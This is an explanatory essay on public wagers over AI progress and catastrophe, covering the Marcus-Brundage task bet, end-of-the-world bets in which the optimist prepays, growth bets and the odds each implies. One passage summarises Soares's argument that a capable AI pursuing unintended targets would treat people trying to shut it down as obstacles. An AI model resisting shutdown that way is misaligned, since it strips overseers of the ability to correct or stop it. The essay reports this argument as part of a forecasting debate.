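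Caplan and Barnett later made a bet much closer to what they still disagreed about. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agreed to pay Barnett if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, about ten times the recent annual growth rate. They modelled it on a bet in which Barnett risked $1,000 worth of shares in a stock-market fund to win $4,000 worth, so he would break even if his chance of winning were 20%. Caplan's stake is $2,000 worth of shares, bought at 2023 prices and valued when the bet ends. They used shares so that neither man would lose out on investment returns during the wait, which could last almost 20 years.

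## Gary Marcus's wagers on human-level AI and other standing offers

Barnett and Besiroglu opened their 2022 bet on AI milestones to anyone who expected AGI soon, and two people accepted. A few weeks later, Gary Marcus made an offer to Elon Musk, who had just said that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus proposed a $100,000 bet that it wouldn't arrive by then.

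### The offer to Elon Musk

Marcus thought the term AGI was too vague to bet on, so he adapted five tasks from work he had done with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In 2029 an AI would have to be able to:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
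- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks, since Marcus thought one or two wouldn't show that it was general. His main argument was that existing methods coped badly with unusual situations, about which AI systems get very little data. He doubted that seven years was long enough to invent better methods and turn them into products.

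The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the $100,000, and other backers soon raised the total to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk didn't answer.

Marcus tried again in April 2024, when Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised that to $10 million, as Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't respond. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He ignored another $1 million offer, according to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

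### What an unanswered offer shows

Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch. But Musk had reasons to ignore them even if he believed it. He had almost nothing to gain financially, since $500,000 is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as 25 cents is of $100,000, and accepting would have given a critic publicity.

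Silence would be strong evidence of bluffing only if sincere people usually accepted such offers. If an executive who believed his own forecast would accept 10% of the time and a bluffer 2%, silence would raise the odds that he was bluffing by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or about 0.12 bits.

The lack of a taker also doesn't show whether the forecast is right. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. At that probability, taking Musk's side of a $500,000 bet at even odds would have an expected profit of $460,000. That estimate may be too high, because in June 2024 Marcus added a rule that a single system had to do the three tasks. He could change the terms because nobody had accepted the offer, which is a weakness of standing offers as commitments.

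Musk had a much better reason to refuse the 2024 offer, because Marcus and Hankejh could have won by finding one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Even someone who expected AI to surpass people at 99% of intellectual work should have turned that bet down. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he wouldn't have taken it in Musk's place either. *2025 in AI predictions*, a year-end review of forecasts, rated Musk's prediction mostly false.

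### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years and expected very rapid progress. They published a list of ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

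If Brundage gives AI a probability p of doing eight tasks, he expects to win 2,000p and lose 20,000(1 − p) on average. These are equal when

p = 20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

Brundage should therefore be at least 91% sure of winning, which is very confident for a bet on ten tasks. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance of doing each one. Marcus breaks even if the chance of AI falling short is only 9%, so the odds are very weak evidence of his own view. He and Brundage added a note asking readers not to infer it from them.

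Both men also promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, $20,000 from Brundage and $2,000 from Marcus, and the winner decides where all of it goes. If they would have given the same sums to charity without the bet, Brundage is risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, and his break-even probability is still 91%. But losing will hardly hurt him if he likes Marcus's charity nearly as much as his own. The pledge therefore removes much of the penalty for overconfidence, though both men said they cared more about making concrete predictions in public than about the money.

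Unusually, both sides agreed in advance that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They didn't say what success on seven would mean. Marcus would win, but an AI that could do seven of these tasks would be extraordinarily capable.

### What the judges have to decide

Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel of judges by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They must decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, defined as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they don't need to see a finished system do it. Brundage therefore can't lose just because no company built an obituary writer, whereas Kapor wins his bet with Kurzweil if nobody enters a machine.

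This clause is fair to Brundage, but it may make the bet harder to judge. Testing eight tasks at the full limit would cost $8 million in computing alone, more than 360 times the money at stake. The judges will probably have to rely on cheaper tests and products that companies built for other purposes. They could easily disagree about what another $1 million would have achieved.

Brundage can't win with ten completely separate systems. Some tailoring is allowed, because people also watch films and practise before they write good screenplays. A general model with different instructions for each task should qualify, but it is less clear whether the judges would accept a model retrained separately for each one. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly so that unpredictable advances in hardware wouldn't decide the bet.

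They also narrowed the task about mathematical proofs after Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later bet against Besiroglu, raised concerns. The AI must now correctly convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. An AI that converted 95% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The proofs may use only theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can build up to by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be decided later.

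### The ten tasks in late 2026

The judges have more than a year before the deadline, so all assessments so far are unofficial. The table starts with the tasks that are easiest to judge objectively.

| Task | How a judge could decide | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 20 papers' proofs into checkable form | Mostly by computer | Looks within reach |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Partly by running tests | AI writes a great deal of code, but "bug-free" is a very high bar |
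| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Look up the cases, then judge the argument | Plausible by the deadline |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, with no invented facts | Check the facts, then judge the writing | Disputed, mainly over invented facts |
| Understand a new novel | Compare answers with those of good readers | Perhaps done by the end of 2025 |
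| Understand a new film, including when to laugh | Compare answers with those of good viewers | Disputed |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Watch it play | Uncertain |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Expert opinion | A possible candidate, with human help |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Taste | No agreed example |
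| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Taste | No agreed example |

In September 2026 Marcus, who has an interest in a low count, wrote that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". *2025 in AI predictions* was slightly more generous at the end of 2025, judging that AI could perhaps pass the novel task but couldn't do any four of the ten. Marcus had predicted early that year that no single system would solve more than four by the end of it, so that forecast was correct.

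Marcus wrote this before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That proof contains 17 million lines of Lean. Converting proofs from 20 ordinary papers seems a much smaller job, although a person would still have to check that each formal theorem matched the one in the paper.

The proof is also the best candidate for the discovery task, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge worked on the proof with the model. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof can count as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. Brundage has a reasonable argument on both points, but he could lose either.

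The coding task is difficult because the code must be free of bugs. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic is evidence of volume and usefulness, but tests usually can't prove that a program has no bugs. Professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a mistake. If the judges take the wording literally, this task could be harder than some of the tasks Marcus and Brundage reserved for exceptional people.

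The outcome of the tasks on legal briefs and biographies could depend on whether AI invents facts, which Marcus still lists among its main failings. Ren and Khoja (2025), who expect fast progress, are more optimistic. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, they used almost exactly the bet's wording and gave an 85% chance that AI could write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without invented cases by the end of 2027.

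The video-game task is hard to assess from games that people have already written about at length. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Marcus and Brundage set a more demanding task, in which the AI must learn almost any new game quickly and solve original puzzles in it.

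The two writing tasks depend most on the judges' taste. In September, Marcus named Pulitzer-worthy novels as something only people can write. Ren and Khoja gave a 70% chance that in early 2028 an AI could write a film script roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film's. However, they only required the script to be "pretty good", which is a much lower standard than an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

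### Who is likely to win

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must do all of the other eight, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of success, AI would do all eight only 43% of the time. But the results will be correlated, as with Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, so Brundage's chances may be better than that.

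In January 2025, soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At those odds, Brundage would lose about $16,300 on average. AI has improved a lot in the nearly two years since that forecast. Marcus still looks more likely to win, largely because the prize-level tasks are so demanding, but at the current pace AI could improve a lot more in the year that remains.

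If Brundage lost, that would be substantial evidence against his confidence. If he put his chance of winning at 91% and Marcus put it at 10%, a loss would multiply Marcus's weight relative to Brundage's by about ten, or 3.3 bits. An observer would learn more about AI's capabilities from the number of tasks it passed than from who won. Brundage and Marcus could easily have given probabilities for each task as well as for the total.

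### Forecasts without stakes

Richard Ren and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, published a long list of separate probabilities on 30 December 2025 on a blog called AI and Its Consequences. They offered no stakes or odds and named no opponent, so these are forecasts rather than a standing bet. But they invited anyone who thought they were badly wrong to publish competing predictions for later comparison.

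Some of Ren and Khoja's questions resemble earlier disputes. They gave a 75% chance that world output would double over some four-year period ending before the end of 2040, which is half of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If a critic put the chance at 10%, Ren and Khoja would gain 2.9 bits if output doubled, and the critic would gain about 1.8 if it didn't. They didn't ask whether output would double within a single year first, so their answer doesn't show whether they expect a slow or a fast takeoff.

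They also warned that their questions were quite correlated, so an observer shouldn't add up the bits from each one as if the questions were independent.

They named Litt as the judge for two mathematical questions. Michael Druggan and a user called Ludwig went further and let Litt's opinion alone decide their bet. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Druggan wins $1,000 if Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has generated interesting mathematical research, and loses $1,000 if Litt says it hasn't. The criterion is vague, but that probably won't matter, because it is hard to imagine Litt saying no after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

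### "AI 2027" and its critics

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and its authors asked sceptics to bet against them. In spring 2025 they announced two bets:

- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Such an AI could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Guillermo Rauch will judge.
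- Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 the scenario would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. The possible judges include Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs available at the time.

The team's median date for the superhuman coder was roughly 2028, so even odds gave them little expected profit on the bet with Basch. They break even against Kulveit if the new scenario has an 11% chance of matching the old one. Team members disagreed about whether the chance was that high. The member who wrote the announcement called the odds "criminal" and thought the team was giving Kulveit money.

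AI Futures Project also complained that most of the offers amounted to the same question, whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. An observer would learn little more from twenty such bets than from one. It asked for conditional bets, such as bets on what would happen if there were an explosion. These would test different parts of the scenario, but they are void if the condition isn't met. In the earlier example with forecasts of 90% and 50%, one researcher expected 0.53 bits from a question. If the condition had a 30% chance of being met, that would fall to 0.16 bits.

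In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* reports that deBoer chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep changing what they mean by AGI. His conditions included unemployment of no more than 18%, labour-force participation of at least 68% among people aged 25 to 54, and real output between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Output could therefore grow by 10.5% a year for three years and stay within that range.

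Each range is very wide, but deBoer would lose if even one condition failed. If ten independent conditions each had a 95% chance of holding, all ten would hold only 60% of the time. One condition was that no official occupational category would lose half its jobs, and zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, thought this could fail simply because some categories are small. In February 2026, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* implied a 61% chance that he would win on his original terms. Alexander balked at those terms, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

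A 2025 bet on the AI market used fewer measures and allowed one to fail. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt put up $5,000 against $25,000 from a different Marcus that there would be a crash by the end of 2026. At least two of three things had to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million.
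- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the end of 2026.

Remmelt needed about a 17% chance of winning to break even, and with less than a month left he looks almost certain to lose. But the thresholds are so low that AI companies' share prices could have fallen far without meeting them.

### An offer that became a growth bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about AI and economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms the same day, and they reached a final agreement within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 in total, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. At these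 stakes, his side breaks even if its probability of winning is 20%.

The terms solve several problems that had troubled Christiano and Yudkowsky. Growth counts only if it exceeds the highest level recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bettors specified an official data series and agreed that only humans count in the population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't change the result. They adjusted the stakes for inflation but put no money in escrow, so payment depends on their reputations. They haven't chosen an arbiter for disputes.

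The bet is also closer to the takeoff debate than most of the AI tests, because it is about whether AI transforms the economy. It can't settle that debate, because it doesn't depend on whether the growth comes before the most powerful systems. If MacAskill's side gave such growth a 40% chance and Moll's side gave it 5%, the growth would favor MacAskill's side by three bits. Its absence would favor Moll's side by only about two-thirds of a bit, and wouldn't be known until early 2034.

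## Bets on catastrophe, where one side cannot collect

MacAskill's side expects to be alive to spend its winnings if AI makes the economy grow explosively, but someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone can't collect on an ordinary bet, whatever the odds. Suppose a doubter stakes $1 million against a pessimist's $1 that humanity will survive until 2030. The pessimist loses $1 if people survive and gets nothing if they don't, so even a pessimist who is 99% sure of extinction should refuse. Christiano's proposed bet on 10% world growth had a similar fault, since only he could ever have collected.

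The usual solution is for the optimist, who doubts the catastrophe will happen, to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, and repays it with a premium if the world survives. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says betting on the end of the world is easy once the optimist prepays. He has made two such bets, the first with Yudkowsky in January 2017.

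### Caplan and Yudkowsky's terms

Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI with goals its makers didn't intend) ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan published the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote.

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would still owe him if an AI killed 99% of people. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if they just build one and release it. If everyone seems to be alive and nothing like AGI has clearly happened, the world counts as surviving, even if someone argues that an AI is deceiving us. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

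Some of these clauses matter only for the record. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect if it ended.

The bet started partly as a joke. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's talent for winning bets to save the world, and the terms required Caplan to say so in his announcement. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong belief, but added that when he imagined what Caplan's winning streak could get him, survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

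### The break-even probability

Suppose money can earn a return of r a year after inflation. A debt of $200 due in 13 years is then worth 200/(1+r)¹³ today. If Yudkowsky gives catastrophe a probability d, he expects to owe the money with probability 1 − d. He breaks even when the expected debt equals the $100 he received:

(1 − d) × 200/(1+r)¹³ = 100

d = 1 − (1+r)¹³/2

At a real interest rate of zero, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 50%. At 2% a year, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, which lowers the break-even probability to about 35%. At about 5.5%, $100 grows to $200, which lowers it to zero. The same formula applies to Caplan, who expects to gain if he thinks catastrophe is less likely than the break-even figure.

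Caplan noticed this himself. He described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's catastrophe.

Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the arrangement differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. His question points to a problem with the bet. A $100 bank loan at 3% above inflation would have left Yudkowsky owing about $147 in 2030 if the world survived, and nothing if it didn't. That would have been better for him than owing Caplan $200, whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 99%, because extinction would cancel either debt.

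Someone with high-interest debt could also take Caplan's money without believing in catastrophe. At 15% a year above inflation, $100 of debt grows to about $615 in 13 years. A borrower who used Caplan's $100 to pay off that debt would owe $200 instead. An onlooker therefore can't infer the borrower's beliefs from the bet without knowing how else the borrower could have raised the money. Sumner conceded that the bet was fine as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

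Yudkowsky had already made a bet that depends less on interest rates. A commenter under Caplan's post reported paying him $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds nonaligned superintelligent AI and it doesn't destroy the world. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of both is 1%. If he thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would build such an AI, he would need to put the chance of surviving it below 2% to expect a profit. This question is much closer to what he and his critics disagree about than whether the world will survive until a particular date. But in the commenter's account the bet has no deadline, so it may never produce a result.

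### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side of at least three bets with larger premiums. He made one of them with Vasco Grilo in 2024. Most of Grilo's donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to favour animal welfare and wanted to raise more money for it. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year for the next decade. Colbourn had told him that AGI was zero to five years away and would probably kill everyone.

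Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. A contributor known as bruce made a smaller arrangement, set out in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025). Repayment on each of its two dates requires a world population of more than one billion. In 2026, Caplan made a bet with Colbourn on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, except that the sums are different and the wait is much shorter.

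| Doubter and pessimist | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives, before inflation adjustment | When due | Implied real interest, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | About 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | About 21% |
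| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | More than 19% |

Colbourn's agreement with bruce costs him almost the same per year as the one with Grilo. He repays bruce 1.5 times the original sum instead of twice, but part of that fell due after only 16 months. No one has publicly reported whether he made the July 2026 payment. The other debts aren't due yet.

Caplan argued that rapid progress since 2017 should make AI pessimists more eager to bet with him, and noted that only Colbourn had followed Yudkowsky. The shorter wait explains much of their reluctance. At a real interest rate of 2%, a pessimist must put the chance of catastrophe at about 46% to break even on the 2026 bet, compared with 35% on the 2017 one. Even someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone by 2030 should therefore turn Caplan down. Caplan still scoffed at extinction, although he had by then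 admitted that his exam bet with Barnett was going badly.

### Why Colbourn accepted

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Grilo's post, thought Colbourn had made a bad bet because he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later, even at a high interest rate. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Over the length of Grilo's bet, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%. Both are less than the €20,000 plus inflation that Colbourn owes Grilo.

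Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for human extinction was slightly after January 2028. By his own estimate, Colbourn therefore had just under a 50% chance of never repaying, so he expected to lose a little on average even with no interest. But he also expected his start-up and cryptocurrency investments to more than double if people survived. An investor who expected such returns could profit from borrowing at 21% without expecting any catastrophe.

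Colbourn said his main reason was to show how seriously he took the danger. He thought a bet large enough to hurt would attract attention, and said he had offered to stake up to $250,000. He also thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the whole problem, because a bet with someone in his own community made the point less effectively.

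One reader objected that a bet made at a financial loss for publicity misleads people about what the bettor believes. The damage is small here because the discussion is public and Colbourn explained himself. Still, an onlooker learns more from his stated median date than from his acceptance of Grilo's terms, because he could have accepted them with a forecast of 30% if he valued the publicity enough.

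The 2017 bet has the opposite problem, since $100 over 13 years is too little to make anyone think hard. One of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the most important question of the day by betting a trivial fraction of one's income. Another thought the result depended most on whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

### Default and collateral

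A doubter who pays first also risks the other side defaulting. Grilo compared the bet with an investment in global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year after inflation. That would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. He was due €20,000 from the bet, so to match that return he needed to receive at least 60% of it on average. He expected to get 90%, which he estimated would add about $8,700 to his donations.

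Default and extinction have the same effect on the lender's expected return. Grilo would break even if he thought there was a 40% chance of extinction and no chance of default, or the reverse. A lender who demands a large premium may therefore just distrust the borrower. A borrower's sincerity can also make the lender more worried about default, because someone who is sure the world is ending has little reason to save for repayment.

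A commenter pressed this point against Colbourn, arguing that if he really thought the world was almost certainly doomed and that money might help save it, he should spend everything and worry about his reputation if he survived. Colbourn replied that he put the probability of doom at only about 60%, and that sacrificing shared trust for short-term gain was the kind of behaviour that had created the danger. Grilo found Colbourn's altruism reassuring and trusted him to pay.

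A stranger would want security, but if Colbourn received €10,000 and locked €20,000 in an account until 2028, he would have €10,000 less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never bet. Yudkowsky had made this objection to him, and some of Grilo's readers agreed. Colbourn would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 of his own money and keep the rest.

A house makes better collateral because its owner can still live in it or rent it out. Colbourn considered using one, but was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He also considered automatic contracts that hold cryptocurrency, but these would have to hold far more than the value of the debt in case the cryptocurrency's price crashed. The template that bruce published treats the repayment as a conditional gift, which might be easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce didn't promise that. Without good security, these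 bets work best between people who already trust each other, and such people are less likely to disagree completely.

### What money is worth before the end

Caplan also said he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Stein-Perlman made a similar point about Colbourn's bet, arguing that someone who expects extinction benefits from extra money only if they spend it beforehand.

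But a person can expect catastrophe and still have good reasons not to borrow much. Suppose someone spends $50,000 a year, and the value they get from spending grows with its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. They are offered $10,000 to spend this year and must repay $20,000 next year if the world survives. Spending $60,000 instead of $50,000 this year adds ln(60/50), or 0.18 units of value. Having only $30,000 to spend next year subtracts ln(50/30), or 0.51 units. They should accept only if the chance of catastrophe is above 64%, whereas the threshold would be 50% if they counted only dollars.

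If they borrowed $20,000 on the same terms, the figure would rise to 79%. The more they borrow, the more certain of catastrophe they need to be, because they are quite likely to survive and be poor. Caplan's challenge works against someone who claims to be nearly certain of catastrophe in the next few years, but it has little force against someone who gives it a 30% chance or mainly expects it after 2035.

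Colbourn avoids part of the problem because he wants PauseAI to use the money to prevent the catastrophe, and isn't trying to enjoy it himself. But if that effort succeeds, he has to repay Grilo, and nobody may be able to tell whether the danger was real.

### Betting on something people can live to see

Another way to let both sides collect is to bet on an event short of extinction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, who suspects AI will transform the world economy but hasn't decided whether the change will be very good or very bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan considers it plausible that at least one dramatic economic change from a list has happened by the end of 2044. Karnofsky could therefore collect after many disasters, provided he and Caplan are alive and money still has value. But a win wouldn't show whether AI was dangerous,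 because a huge boom would also count.

A pessimist could also bet on policies that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. Suppose they give a moratorium a 30% chance of passing, and think they have a 90% chance of being alive to use the money if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. They could pay up to about 44 cents for a coupon worth $1 if it passes, since they would often be dead if they lost. This gives them a reason to bet, but it also makes the price a poor guide to their beliefs. An onlooker who saw them pay 40 cents would overestimate the chance they give the moratorium.

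In late 2023, Alexander Turner tried and failed to agree on a bet with Nate Soares about one of the premises behind the fear of extinction. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argued that an AI can't become good at long, difficult tasks without starting to behave as if it wants things. He meant that it keeps steering towards some target despite obstacles, and made no claim about its feelings. He thought the target would very probably differ from the one its programmers intended, and that an AI good at removing obstacles would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

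Turner asked for predictions that would distinguish this theory from others, and offered two of his own:

- He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges could be people, or language models that agreed with people well enough on similar tasks.
- If so, he gave an 85% chance that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it.

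Together these put the chance of an AI that was a successful novelist but still a tool at about 60%. If Soares had put it at 15%, Turner would have gained two bits of credit if such an AI appeared, and Soares about 1.1 if it didn't. But Turner admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that a proper definition would need several scientific advances.

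Turner didn't think he needed a formal definition. He suggested asking several AI researchers to rate how much the system seemed to want things, and leaving the bet unresolved if the answer wasn't obvious. This seems workable, and Soares's description suggests a further test. Researchers could put obstacles in an AI's way and record whether it kept pursuing the assigned task, gave up, or pursued something else. Persistence alone would be weak evidence, because a good tool might also keep working on its assigned task. An AI that repeatedly pursued a target nobody had given it would be much better evidence for Soares's view. Without a probability from Soares, neither man could gain credit over the other when the deadline passed.

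Bets on such premises would allow people to gain or lose reputation before any catastrophe. A pessimist can't gain reputation by correctly forecasting extinction itself, since nobody would be left to admit that the pessimist was right. The doubter gains some credit if humanity survives, but usually not much. Compared with someone who is almost sure that humanity will survive until 2030, a forecaster who gives extinction by then a 50% chance loses one bit if people survive, and one who gives it a 10% chance loses only 0.15 bits.

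## Why so few disputes produce a bet

Researchers who disagree about AI have bet on chess, pictures, exams and economic growth, but seldom on the question they were arguing about. Most propositions close to that question need a long wait or someone's opinion to settle, and the ones that were easiest to settle were mostly only indirectly related to it.

| Parties | Proposition | Odds | Judge | Settlement | Closeness to the dispute |
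|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and others v. Levy, 1968 | A program beats Levy at chess by 1978 | Even | The score | Levy won | Close on the date, but no test of whether it would ever happen |
| Kurzweil v. Kapor, 2002 | A machine passes a two-hour Turing test by the end of 2029 | Even | Three judges chosen by a committee | Open | Fairly close |
| Yudkowsky v. Caplan, 2017 | AI ends the world before 2030 | $100 now for $200 later | None needed | Open | Close, but only Caplan can ever collect at the end |
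| Yudkowsky v. Christiano, 2021 | About a dozen candidates | Rarely stated | None | No bet | Varied |
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% against 8% | Christiano, from public announcements | Yudkowsky won | Distant, since it mostly tested timing |
| Alexander v. Vitor, 2022 | AI draws three of five scenes by June 2025 | Even | The bettors, then Gwern | Alexander won | Close |
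| Two readers v. Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | AI reaches two of seven milestones by 2026 or 2030 | Even, or 3 to 1 | Mostly public documents | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early | Distant |
| Barnett v. Caplan, 2023 | AI gets As on five of six exams by January 2029 | Even | Caplan, with a right of appeal | Open | In between |
| Turner v. Soares, 2023 | AI writes good novels while remaining a tool | Only Turner gave figures | None agreed | No bet | Very close |
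| Brundage v. Marcus, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage risks $10 to win $1 | A panel both men accept | Open | Close |
| MacAskill's side v. Moll's side, 2026 | US output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | 4 to 1 | Official statistics | Open | Close on growth, but no test of what comes first |

The 1968 bet closely matched the dispute and was easy to settle, because the two sides disagreed about chess and a chess match has a score. The 2026 growth bet comes closest to doing both. The table probably makes betting look easier than it is, since people who try to agree on terms and give up rarely publish the attempt.

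*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares arguments about extinction, jobs and social relationships that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and only secondarily about morals. Outcomes can settle disagreements about causes and predictions, unlike moral ones, so these disputes ought to produce bets. Something other than a difference in values must explain why so few do.

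### Both sides expect the same next few years

Two people can disagree enormously about where AI is going and still have almost nothing to bet on this year. Suppose A gives a 50% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 and B gives it 5%. They agree about the warning signs. If the catastrophe is coming, there is a 35% chance each year of a serious accident involving AI. If it isn't coming, the chance is 25%. Their forecasts for an accident next year are then:

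A: 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 25% = 30%

B: 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 25% = 25.5%

A and B disagree tenfold about the probability of the catastrophe, but their probabilities of an accident differ by only 4.5 percentage points. A coupon that pays $100 if there is an accident therefore gives them $4.50 of expected gain to share. By the formula for expected evidence, A expects to earn about 0.007 bits of credit from next year's result and only about 0.07 bits from ten years of results. The final outcome would be far more informative, giving A 3.3 bits if the catastrophe happens and B 0.9 bits if it doesn't.

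A better warning sign would change this. If it had an 80% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 10% chance otherwise, A would forecast it at 45% and B at 13.5%. A single result would then be worth 0.42 bits to A on average, nearly 60 times as much as with the weaker sign. So a bet depends less on how much A and B disagree about 2050 than on how different the two futures would look beforehand.

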